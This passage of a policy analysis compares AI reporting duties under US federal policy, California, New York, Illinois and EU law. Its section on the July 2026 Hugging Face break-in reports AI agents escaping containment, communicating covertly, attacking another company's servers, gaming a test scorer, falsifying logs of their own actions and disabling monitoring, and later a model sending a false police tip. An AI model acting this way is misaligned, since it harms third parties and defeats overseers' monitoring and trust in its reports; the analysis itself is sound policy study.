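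In this case the policy would bring the discovery to the government's attention, because the company cannot explain why its statements were false without revealing what the model can do, and full cooperation would require it to hand over the test results. But the information could arrive six months after the tests, and it would go to fraud prosecutors, who have no particular role in patching browsers. The company's duty to put things right also covers only the misconduct. It would have to correct its statements, discipline those responsible and improve its controls. It might do all of that and go on selling the same model with an accurate description.

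The policy also offers leniency to a developer that lied about its model and then reveals the test results, but it offers no benefit for disclosing to one that told the truth or stayed silent. That is reasonable in a policy for dealing with crime, but it makes the policy a poor way to learn about dangerous models, since the government would hear mainly from companies that had already deceived someone.

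### Civil claims, state authorities and individuals

A declination settles only what federal prosecutors will do to the company. The policy does not stop the hospital in the example from suing over the false sales claims, or the investors from suing over the funding round. Under the 2025 text, the department publishes every declination, which would tell potential claimants that there had been misconduct and roughly what it was. The company would have had to compensate victims to get the declination, which might reduce what they could recover in court.

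State attorneys general could bring their own cases under state fraud or consumer protection law, and Florida's and California's suits against OpenAI suggest that some would want to. Federal civil agencies also make their own decisions. The SEC, which could pursue the lie to investors, has its own approach to self-reporting and cooperation, as do the parts of the Commerce and Treasury departments that enforce export controls and sanctions. A company might therefore have to approach several authorities at once, and leniency from one might not influence the others.

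The policy does not protect individuals either, and prosecuting them is part of its purpose. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said when announcing it that the incentives would bring companies forward "so that we may hold accountable the individual wrongdoers", according to the Department of Justice. The department first used the policy in March 2026, when it declined to prosecute a medical device manufacturer that had disclosed a foreign bribery scheme but at the same time charged individuals responsible for the scheme, Seyfarth reports.

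In the example, then, the company could earn its declination partly by giving prosecutors the evidence against its chief executive. If the chief executive also decides whether the company reports, the promise to the company may not be enough to get it to disclose. The Department of Justice's *Corporate Enforcement* describes a separate Criminal Division pilot that offers non-prosecution agreements to some individuals who disclose their own part in certain corporate crimes, cooperate fully and return what they gained. The pilot may give a guilty executive a reason to come forward alone, but it offers nothing to an engineer who has found a dangerous capability and done nothing wrong.

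## Reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois

A legislature, unlike a self-disclosure programme, can make companies report a finding even when no one has broken the law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to report certain things to the state. Only California's was in force when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

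California's lawmakers seem to have had capability discoveries in mind. The opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) say that prompt incident reports help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" in models that may threaten the public. But in nearly all the incidents that companies must report, somebody has already been harmed.

### Who must report in California

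SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training on the same model count towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only a large one faces a penalty for failing to. A start-up with revenue of $400 million and a very dangerous model could not be fined under the law for failing to report an incident, and it would not have to send the state any risk assessments. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous too, but left them to future legislation.

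The fine for a large developer depends on how serious the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect it. For a company just over the revenue threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Either maximum is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, so bad publicity from a state lawsuit is probably the stronger deterrent.

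### The events that count as incidents

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

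Deception is the only category that does not require harm. Theft of the weights is reportable only if someone is hurt, so the theft of a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would not be reportable on its own. According to the committee analysis, late amendments limited some categories to events that actually result in harm.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

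The definition is therefore narrower for hacking than for weapons. It covers a model that helps a person build a biological weapon. But suppose a criminal has a model find a flaw in hospital software and write the exploit, then checks the code and launches the attack himself. The definition may not cover that, even if many patients die, because a human supervised the attack. Mythos Preview often needed no help after the first instruction, so its developer could reasonably foresee unsupervised attacks as well. Lawyers could still argue about whether the first instruction counted as supervision.

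The developer in the common test would have no incident to report. Nobody has stolen the model, lost control of it or come to harm, and being good at hacking is not the same as deceiving the developer. If the model tricked the developer's monitoring during the test, however, the developer might have to report the trick, though not the hacking ability. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), notes that deception does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A hacking test is designed to elicit hacking, so that exception might not apply.

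A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines require an incident, so discovering that a model could shut down hospitals would not by itself trigger the 24-hour deadline. CalMatters, a news site that covers California politics, describes that deadline more broadly, as applying when a company believes "a risk" poses an imminent threat.

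Even a real break-in may not fit the state definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions recent assessments that state laws may be poorly suited to events like OpenAI's in July.

There are still good reasons to make harm the trigger for reporting. Harm is usually easier to recognise than a dangerous ability, and a trigger based on ability needs a threshold above which a model counts as dangerous. Models improve so quickly that a threshold fixed in a statute could soon cover every new release. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, defends mandated transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

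However, SB 53 already requires large developers to address much of this difficulty. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. The legislature could have required a confidential report whenever a model crossed one of those thresholds. This would have given developers a reason to set their thresholds high, but the state could at least have seen where they set them.

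A developer can create a duty for itself to report dangerous capabilities. Kodama and Chen point out that the commitments in a published framework are legally binding. If a large developer promised in its framework to tell the federal government within ten days of finding a dangerous capability, breaking that promise could cost it up to $1 million. A developer that made no such promise would not face that penalty, so the rule also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

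### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a capability report in a separate duty that applies only to large developers. They must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, even if no incident has occurred. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that these provisions address the danger that a model can pose even when only a company's employees use it, for instance if it gets round the company's oversight.

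The developer must file a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office in writing. A dangerous finding does not change the due date. Suppose a developer files on the last day of each quarter. On 2 April it finds in testing that a new model can break into hospital networks, and on 20 May it releases the model. Its next summary is due on 30 June, almost six weeks after the release.

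Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using it. If a developer's quarterly filing dates fell at random, one would land in a 42-day period a little under half the time. The chance of a useful report would be lower still, because staff learned what the model could do gradually over those weeks. The statute mentions "written updates, as appropriate", and a developer could use one to send an urgent finding early. But the phrase may refer only to changes in the schedule, and it sets no deadline.

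The summary might also leave out the finding, because the duty concerns risk from internal use, and much of the danger from a model that is good at hacking comes from outsiders getting hold of it. A developer that ran the model on isolated machines and gave access to a few trusted staff might truthfully conclude that internal use posed little risk. Stricter precautions would therefore make the summary less alarming.

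Anthropic's 24-hour review before staff could use Mythos Preview shows another limitation. Anthropic was checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, so the review might well have counted as an assessment of internal use. But it took place before staff had discovered most of what the model could do, so a summary of that review alone would have given California very little information about the flaws in other people's software.

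Kodama and Chen list autonomous cyberattacks among the risks that SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage, so a developer could not leave hacking out of its assessments, as Anthropic did under its voluntary policy. But the developer decides how much detail to include in the summary. The statute does not require it to attach test results, name the vulnerable software or hand over the full assessment. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may prevent the worst omissions, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

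Cal OES, the office that receives the summary, could understand it, because the office includes the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The reporting portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* is on the center's website. Passing the information to the federal government would be harder. SB 53 explicitly allows state officials to send it incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but has no such provision for internal-use summaries. It also requires the office to restrict summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Officials might find another legal basis for contacting CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, but a developer could not assume that information given to California would reach CISA.

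### Reports published at release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Anthropic probably had to publish one for Mythos Preview. The report contains mostly basic facts, such as the release date and the languages the model supports. Large developers must also include risk summaries and state how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

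If a developer publishes at the last permitted moment, the government learns the information at the same time as the public. That is too late for an agency to use it to help software companies fix flaws before customers get the model. Publication helps later scrutiny and makes a false denial riskier, but it would fail the common test unless the developer chose to publish early.

Even the date of deployment can be uncertain. Giving a model to another organisation does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Some Project Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, and they could reasonably have been both evaluating it and using it to secure their own software. If evaluation was the primary purpose, no report was due during that time, but if securing software was, Anthropic might have owed a report in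 March.

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that the developer does not release. Narayan (2026) notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A developer that cancels a release because of a frightening test result has probably made the safer choice, but SB 53 would have required it to publish its assessment only if it had released the model.

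Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full text for five years. Redaction is sensible when the passage would help criminals attack unpatched software, but a government would most want to see that same passage, and the statute does not require developers to send officials the unredacted version.

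### What protection a reporter gets

Incident reports and internal-use reports sent to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist or competitor could not obtain them with a records request. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised, combined information each year about the incidents it has reviewed.

The exemption does not clearly cover a voluntary report of a capability. Suppose the developer in the common test wrote to the office the day after its tests instead of waiting for its quarterly summary. Its letter would not be an incident report. It might count as a report of an internal-use assessment if the developer framed it that way, but otherwise the developer would have to rely on general exemptions in the public-records law. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it to wait until the summary was due.

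Before sharing an incident report, state officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they may still share it.

SB 53 gives the reporter no immunity and does not limit how a report may be used. Its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". An exemption from public-records requests does not create a privilege in court, so a summary could become evidence in a later lawsuit, just as a test report could. A developer that has to file a summary might therefore make it as bland as the law allows.

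SB 53 prohibits a developer from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the attorney general or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if no incident or violation has occurred. An engineer who had tested a dangerous model might therefore be legally protected for telling the government about it, even though the employer would have no duty to report it and no protection for doing so.

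However, it would be hard to say when that danger becomes "specific and substantial". An engineer would have a strong claim if the company was about to release the model without safeguards, but might not if the company was keeping it on an isolated machine while contacting software maintainers. The protection also excludes contractors, whom the legislature removed from the bill in late amendments.

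### How New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including its four kinds of incident and its definition of catastrophic risk. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between the New York and California laws minor but meaningful. Most of them concern how quickly developers must report and who sees the reports.

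| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident trigger | Four kinds of event, three of which require harm | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the state agrees to |
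| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection | Public-records exemption; no immunity or use limit | Same | Same |
| Would the state learn of the common-test finding before release? | Only if a summary falls due in time and includes it | Same, unless the state adds a duty by regulation | Only if a summary falls due in time and includes it |

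Legislators negotiated New York's shorter deadline with Governor Kathy Hochul, who had proposed California's 15 days and a duty to report only when an incident had definitely taken place. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators won a 72-hour limit and a duty that also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

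Adding reasonable belief is useful because it prevents a company from delaying its report until its investigation has removed every doubt. But the belief must still be that an incident *has occurred*. The developer in the common test is quite sure of its finding but has had no incident, so shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours does not affect it.

### Illinois: audits and a second recipient

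Illinois legislators knew about Mythos when they finished their law. At the signing on 6 July 2026, the law's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded to the model as an example of the dangers of AI, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the signing. Yet the law would not have required Anthropic to report the model's hacking ability as an incident, because it uses the same definition of an incident as California's law.

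The main addition in Illinois is an annual independent audit, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists among the law's distinctive features. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the audits and the duty to publish a risk framework until 2028. Auditors will be able to see unredacted documents and any other material they reasonably need, so they might well come across a test report that shows a dangerous capability.

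The auditors' job, however, is to check whether the company has complied with its transparency duties. A company that handled the finding as its framework required could receive a clean audit. The law does not require auditors to alert the state to a dangerous model, and it lets the company impose confidentiality requirements on them. The state then gets a redacted copy of the audit report up to 30 days after the company does. An annual audit could expose a developer that habitually leaves findings out of its summaries, but it would usually come too late to warn anyone about a particular model.

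Illinois also makes reporting slightly riskier. Incident reports there go directly to the attorney general, who can sue the company for violations, as well as to the state's emergency management agency. Internal-use summaries go to the agency, but the law also requires the attorney general to protect any such reports, which suggests that the legislature expected both offices to see them. The law creates no new right for private individuals to sue over violations, but, as in California, it preserves all existing legal remedies, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence case.

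The developer in the common test would thus do little better by reporting in Illinois than in California. It could describe the finding in a quarterly summary, which would be exempt from public-records requests, but would have no assurance about how the attorney general might use the information.

### New York: wider sharing and the power to add duties

New York's law does more to get reports to people who can act on them. Companies will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. If a summary showed that a model could break into hospital networks, the office could forward it to CISA. Narayan proposes that the department also share confidential reports with other states through an existing financial-regulatory platform, and argues that this would need no new legislation.

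The drawback for the company is that the office must also consider sending summaries to the New York attorney general. The office may weigh trade secrets and national security when it shares them, but unlike officials in California and Illinois, it does not have to. Sharing a report widely makes it more useful for fixing software, but also shows it to more people who might sue. New York's legislature could not avoid that tradeoff without limiting how reports can be used.

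The confidentiality rule also has a small flaw. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires companies to send internal-use summaries under section 1422, but its exemption from public-records requests refers to internal-use reports made under section 1421. The mistake remains in the codified law, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). A court would probably give the exemption its intended meaning, and a separate clause protects reports the office has passed to another government body. But a company deciding how frank to be might not want to rely on a court to correct the cross-reference.

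New York may be able to change what companies must report without new legislation. The Act lets the new office make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Its examples include information after a critical safety incident and the sharing of plans and protocols, but the list is not exhaustive. The office could try to require developers to report confidentially within, say, ten days of finding that a model has crossed one of their own capability thresholds. A developer might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that the legislature chose to require reports of incidents, not capabilities.

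California's officials have no comparable power. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law each year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Those recommendations could change which companies have to report, but not what counts as an incident. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and the government checks their claims. The report concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The state would need to do more to cover capability discoveries, because better incident reporting would still miss a discovery that had not led to an incident.

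If New York adopted a capability rule, a developer in the situation the common test describes would have to report before release and could be fined up to $1 million for a first failure to do so. The rule could keep the report from journalists, but it could not give the developer immunity from lawsuits, because the Act preserves every existing legal remedy and the office cannot override the Act by regulation.

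## The Hugging Face break-in and the companies' own disclosures

The first serious test of California's reporting law came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's servers. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in. OpenAI published an account anyway, and in November the state sued the company, relying partly on OpenAI's own disclosures.

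### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. Hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July and lasted about two and a half days.

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. In its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It said its agents had broken in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *California sues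 OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

This order of events shows a weakness in reporting deadlines, which usually start when the developer learns of an incident. A developer that monitors its tests poorly may learn of an incident late, and can then report it late without breaking the rule.

OpenAI let outside researchers examine its records. Two people from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, which also studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

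Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer give them a pass anyway. METR found that the agents who broke in were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Hugging Face had concluded that they were trying to get the answers. METR also found that they joined the attack even though they recognised that it went beyond their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had also falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

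METR could investigate only on terms that OpenAI accepted. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could examine and could remove anything that was not already public. The researchers examined neither how OpenAI had handled the incident nor a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

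METR acknowledges in a footnote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers depends less on being invited back. But OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, while California complains that its subpoenas produced very little.

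### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The hack does not appear to fit any of the law's four kinds of incident.

Three of the four require harm, and the public accounts of the break-in mention no injuries. They also describe agents getting into other people's systems rather than anyone stealing OpenAI's weights.

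No catastrophic risk had materialised either, since access to five customer datasets falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the law's definition.

OpenAI had lost control of hundreds of agents, but the break-in was not reportable as a loss of control because that category also requires death or bodily injury, and the break-in exposed only data. It would have been reportable if the agents had disabled a computer and a hospital patient had died as a result.

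The deception category is harder to dismiss because it requires no injury, though a reasonable lawyer could have argued either side. The agents had falsified records of what they did, and the test was one of hacking, not one designed to elicit deception. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, while the law concerns deception aimed at a developer's controls or monitoring. The law also requires that the deception materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have argued that small falsifications did not.

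Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published its findings on the falsified records, so officials may have known less about the deception in August than is public now. This is a practical problem with a reporting trigger that depends on what a model was trying to do, because finding that out may take weeks of work on thousands of pages of transcripts. The reasonable-belief wording in New York and Illinois would help, but California's law lacks it.

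OpenAI might not have disclosed the attack any sooner under a legal duty to report. Its public announcement came ten days after the attack began, and SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery. The duty would have added a legal penalty for silence, and perhaps a confidential channel for details that OpenAI did not want to publish. OpenAI may also have described the episode in one of its periodic summaries of risk from internal use, but those are confidential.

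If, under this decision, agents can spend more than two days breaking into another company without causing a reportable incident, then the common test, in which a developer finds under containment that a model *could* do so, is not a reportable incident either.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, which has its own reporting rules. Then, on 21 August, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It was the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

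OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, before release. Developers would have to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

Because it includes the word "could," the definition seems to cover near misses. For example, an agent that tried and failed to enter a hospital's network could have compromised patients' records. The definition would also have covered the July break-in without anyone having to show an injury.

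It is less clear whether the definition would cover the discovery of a capability. When Mythos Preview wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser in a test, it produced something that could be used to bypass a third party's security. A regulator might say this conduct meets the definition, but a developer would reply that attacking software on its own isolated machine threatens nobody's confidential information. A legislature that wanted developers to report findings from contained tests would have to require it explicitly.

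The proposal, as the press described it, also concentrated on monitoring. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents it as a step beyond reporting. Monitoring would address OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents, but a developer can monitor a model thoroughly, learn that it is dangerous and tell no one. The amendment would also need to require developers to report what they find.

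State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, now says California made a mistake in choosing it over his broader bill, SB 1047, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

SB 1047 would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Qualifying incidents included a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested. That describes the July agents fairly well, although OpenAI could have disputed whether attacking a test's scoring system made mass casualties more likely. SB 1047, too, would probably have missed the Mythos Preview finding. As is common in tests, the testers had told the model to find flaws, so it was doing what they requested.

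Other critics questioned OpenAI's motives. An expert told *Fortune* that the request might protect the company's lead by hindering competitors, and might help it look responsible to regulators and investors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive quoted in the same article, said smaller firms may be less able to absorb the costs. OpenAI's statements give this some support. It said that securing its tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and since it has already paid for such controls, it would lose little if the law required everyone else to buy them.

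This is a reason to check who the rule would burden, but the same rule could benefit both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Legislators could limit the advantage by applying the monitoring duty only to developers above SB 53's revenue threshold, but the duty would then not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

By late August OpenAI had also disclosed a finding much closer to the common test. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that, according to OpenAI, an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Officials learned of this dangerous capability before the model's release because OpenAI chose to publish the finding. A competitor with the same result could have kept it private or mentioned it only briefly in a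 quarterly summary.

### Anthropic's report of October 2026

Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic published a broader account on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, both in tests and during the company's own use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

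In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the problem, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic could have stayed silent more easily than OpenAI, which matters when judging how candid each company was. Hugging Face already knew that someone had attacked it, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the July break-in secret for long. The Philadelphia police had apparently discarded the tip without knowing that an AI had sent it, and might never have found out if Anthropic had said nothing. None of SB 53's four kinds of incident obviously fits a false tip that hurt nobody, so silence would probably have been lawful in California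 too.

Anthropic received a public rebuke after reporting voluntarily, but the police objected to how late the report came. A clear deadline would have helped both sides, because the police would have heard sooner and Anthropic could have shown that it had met a standard. Without a deadline, the recipient of a voluntary report decides afterwards whether it came soon enough.

The case also shows why incident reports are a poor substitute for capability reports. A small model with live access to a police website caused an incident, while tests on isolated machines revealed Mythos Preview's far greater hacking ability. A government that collected only incident reports would learn a lot about careless internet access but might hear nothing about the most capable model if its developer had contained it well.

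### What followed OpenAI's disclosure

On 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the letter as a demand for transparency and accountability. OpenAI promised to give the relevant authorities a technical report after finishing its review, and to publish its findings.

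Alabama went further and issued a subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include every event described in OpenAI's blog post about it, so investigators used the company's voluntary account to decide what to ask for. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, the state also asked for the name of everyone at the company who had raised a safety concern. Those employees could be valuable witnesses, but engineers at other companies may hesitate to put their concerns in writing if doing so could put them on such a list.

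California opened its own investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports from the same day that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. California sued on 16 November.

### What California alleges

The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public-nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. An event below the reporting threshold can therefore still lead to a large lawsuit.

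According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during experiments and told the public that it did so under strict control and constant oversight. The state says that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and that its agents carried out similar attacks elsewhere, including on foreign government databases holding sensitive health information.

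The state is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from those practices. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each misled customer as a violation, the total could be far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order changing how it tests models might cost more than either penalty.

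Several of the state's allegations draw on OpenAI's disclosures. Xinhua reports that the state contrasts the more than 80 losses of control OpenAI admitted to it with the 27 incidents the company had made public. According to Boone, the complaint also cites both an October announcement and a research report from a month later. In the announcement, OpenAI said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The research report found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

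### Does the suit show that candour is dangerous?

A lawyer for another developer could take what happened to OpenAI as a warning. The company announced an event that state law did not require it to report, invited outside investigators in and published two rounds of findings. It then faced the attorneys general's letter, subpoenas from at least two states and a lawsuit that quotes its own statements.

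But the suit concerns an actual intrusion, in which agents entered another company's servers and accessed its customers' data. The state says they did the same to others. A developer that discovers a hacking ability in a sealed test hasn't entered anyone's system, so there is no victim to complain to an attorney general. It would be much harder to argue that a test result kept inside one company interferes with a community's rights.

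Much of the case also concerns candour. The state accuses OpenAI of making misleading promises about its safeguards and refusing to describe all the incidents it knew about. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents hurts OpenAI because it published the smaller number. A fuller account in August would have removed that gap, but it would also have given the state 53 more incidents to ask about.

OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out is also some evidence against the fear that disclosure leads to lawsuits. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own that summer. If disclosure alone had provoked the suit, they would have been obvious defendants too. The scale of the July attack and the quarrel over the subpoenas seem to explain the suit better.

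Still, a developer cannot fully rely on the distinction between an intrusion and a finding. OpenAI's research report on supervision described a general tendency of capable models, with no victim or break-in, and the state used it anyway. If the developer in the common test reported its finding in April and its model escaped in July, the state could also use the April report to prove what the company had known.

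A use limit could reduce that risk only for some kinds of disclosure. It could stop the state from using a confidential report the developer sent to a safety agency, such as an early list of all 80 losses of control. It would not protect a blog post, which anyone can read, and it would probably not cover answers to a subpoena from an attorney general already investigating. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had a reason to give the agency the full list in August, before the state began asking for it.

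## Reporting duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that places AI models or products on the EU market, including American ones. Its strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers.

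A developer may have to send the AI Office three kinds of document, and only the Model Report is likely to describe a dangerous capability that has not harmed anyone.

| Document | What makes it due | Deadline | What it reveals about capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification (Article 52) | The model meets the condition for systemic risk, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | Usually little beyond the computing power used |
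| Serious-incident report (Article 55) | An event in which the model contributed to serious harm | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | What the model did in that event |
| Safety and Security Model Report (Code of Practice) | Release on the EU market | Day of release, or up to 15 business days later for the full version | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities |

Developers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Kodama and Chen name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta as one that declined.

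### Incident reports

Article 55(1)(c) requires developers to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

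The words "leads to" exclude a finding that a model could cause harm but hasn't. "Indirectly" allows for a long chain of causes, but the chain must end in harm. A developer may have to report if its model writes an exploit that one criminal sells and another uses to shut down a power station. A test showing that the model *could* write that exploit doesn't meet the definition. Recital 115 in the Act's preamble, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports this reading. It describes the duty as arising when the development or use of a model "causes a serious incident".

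*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* observes that legislators defined a serious incident as a risk that has already materialised. This is odd in a law organised around risk, meaning harm that may or may not occur. The Act's threshold for harm is much lower than California's, since serious injury to one person is enough.

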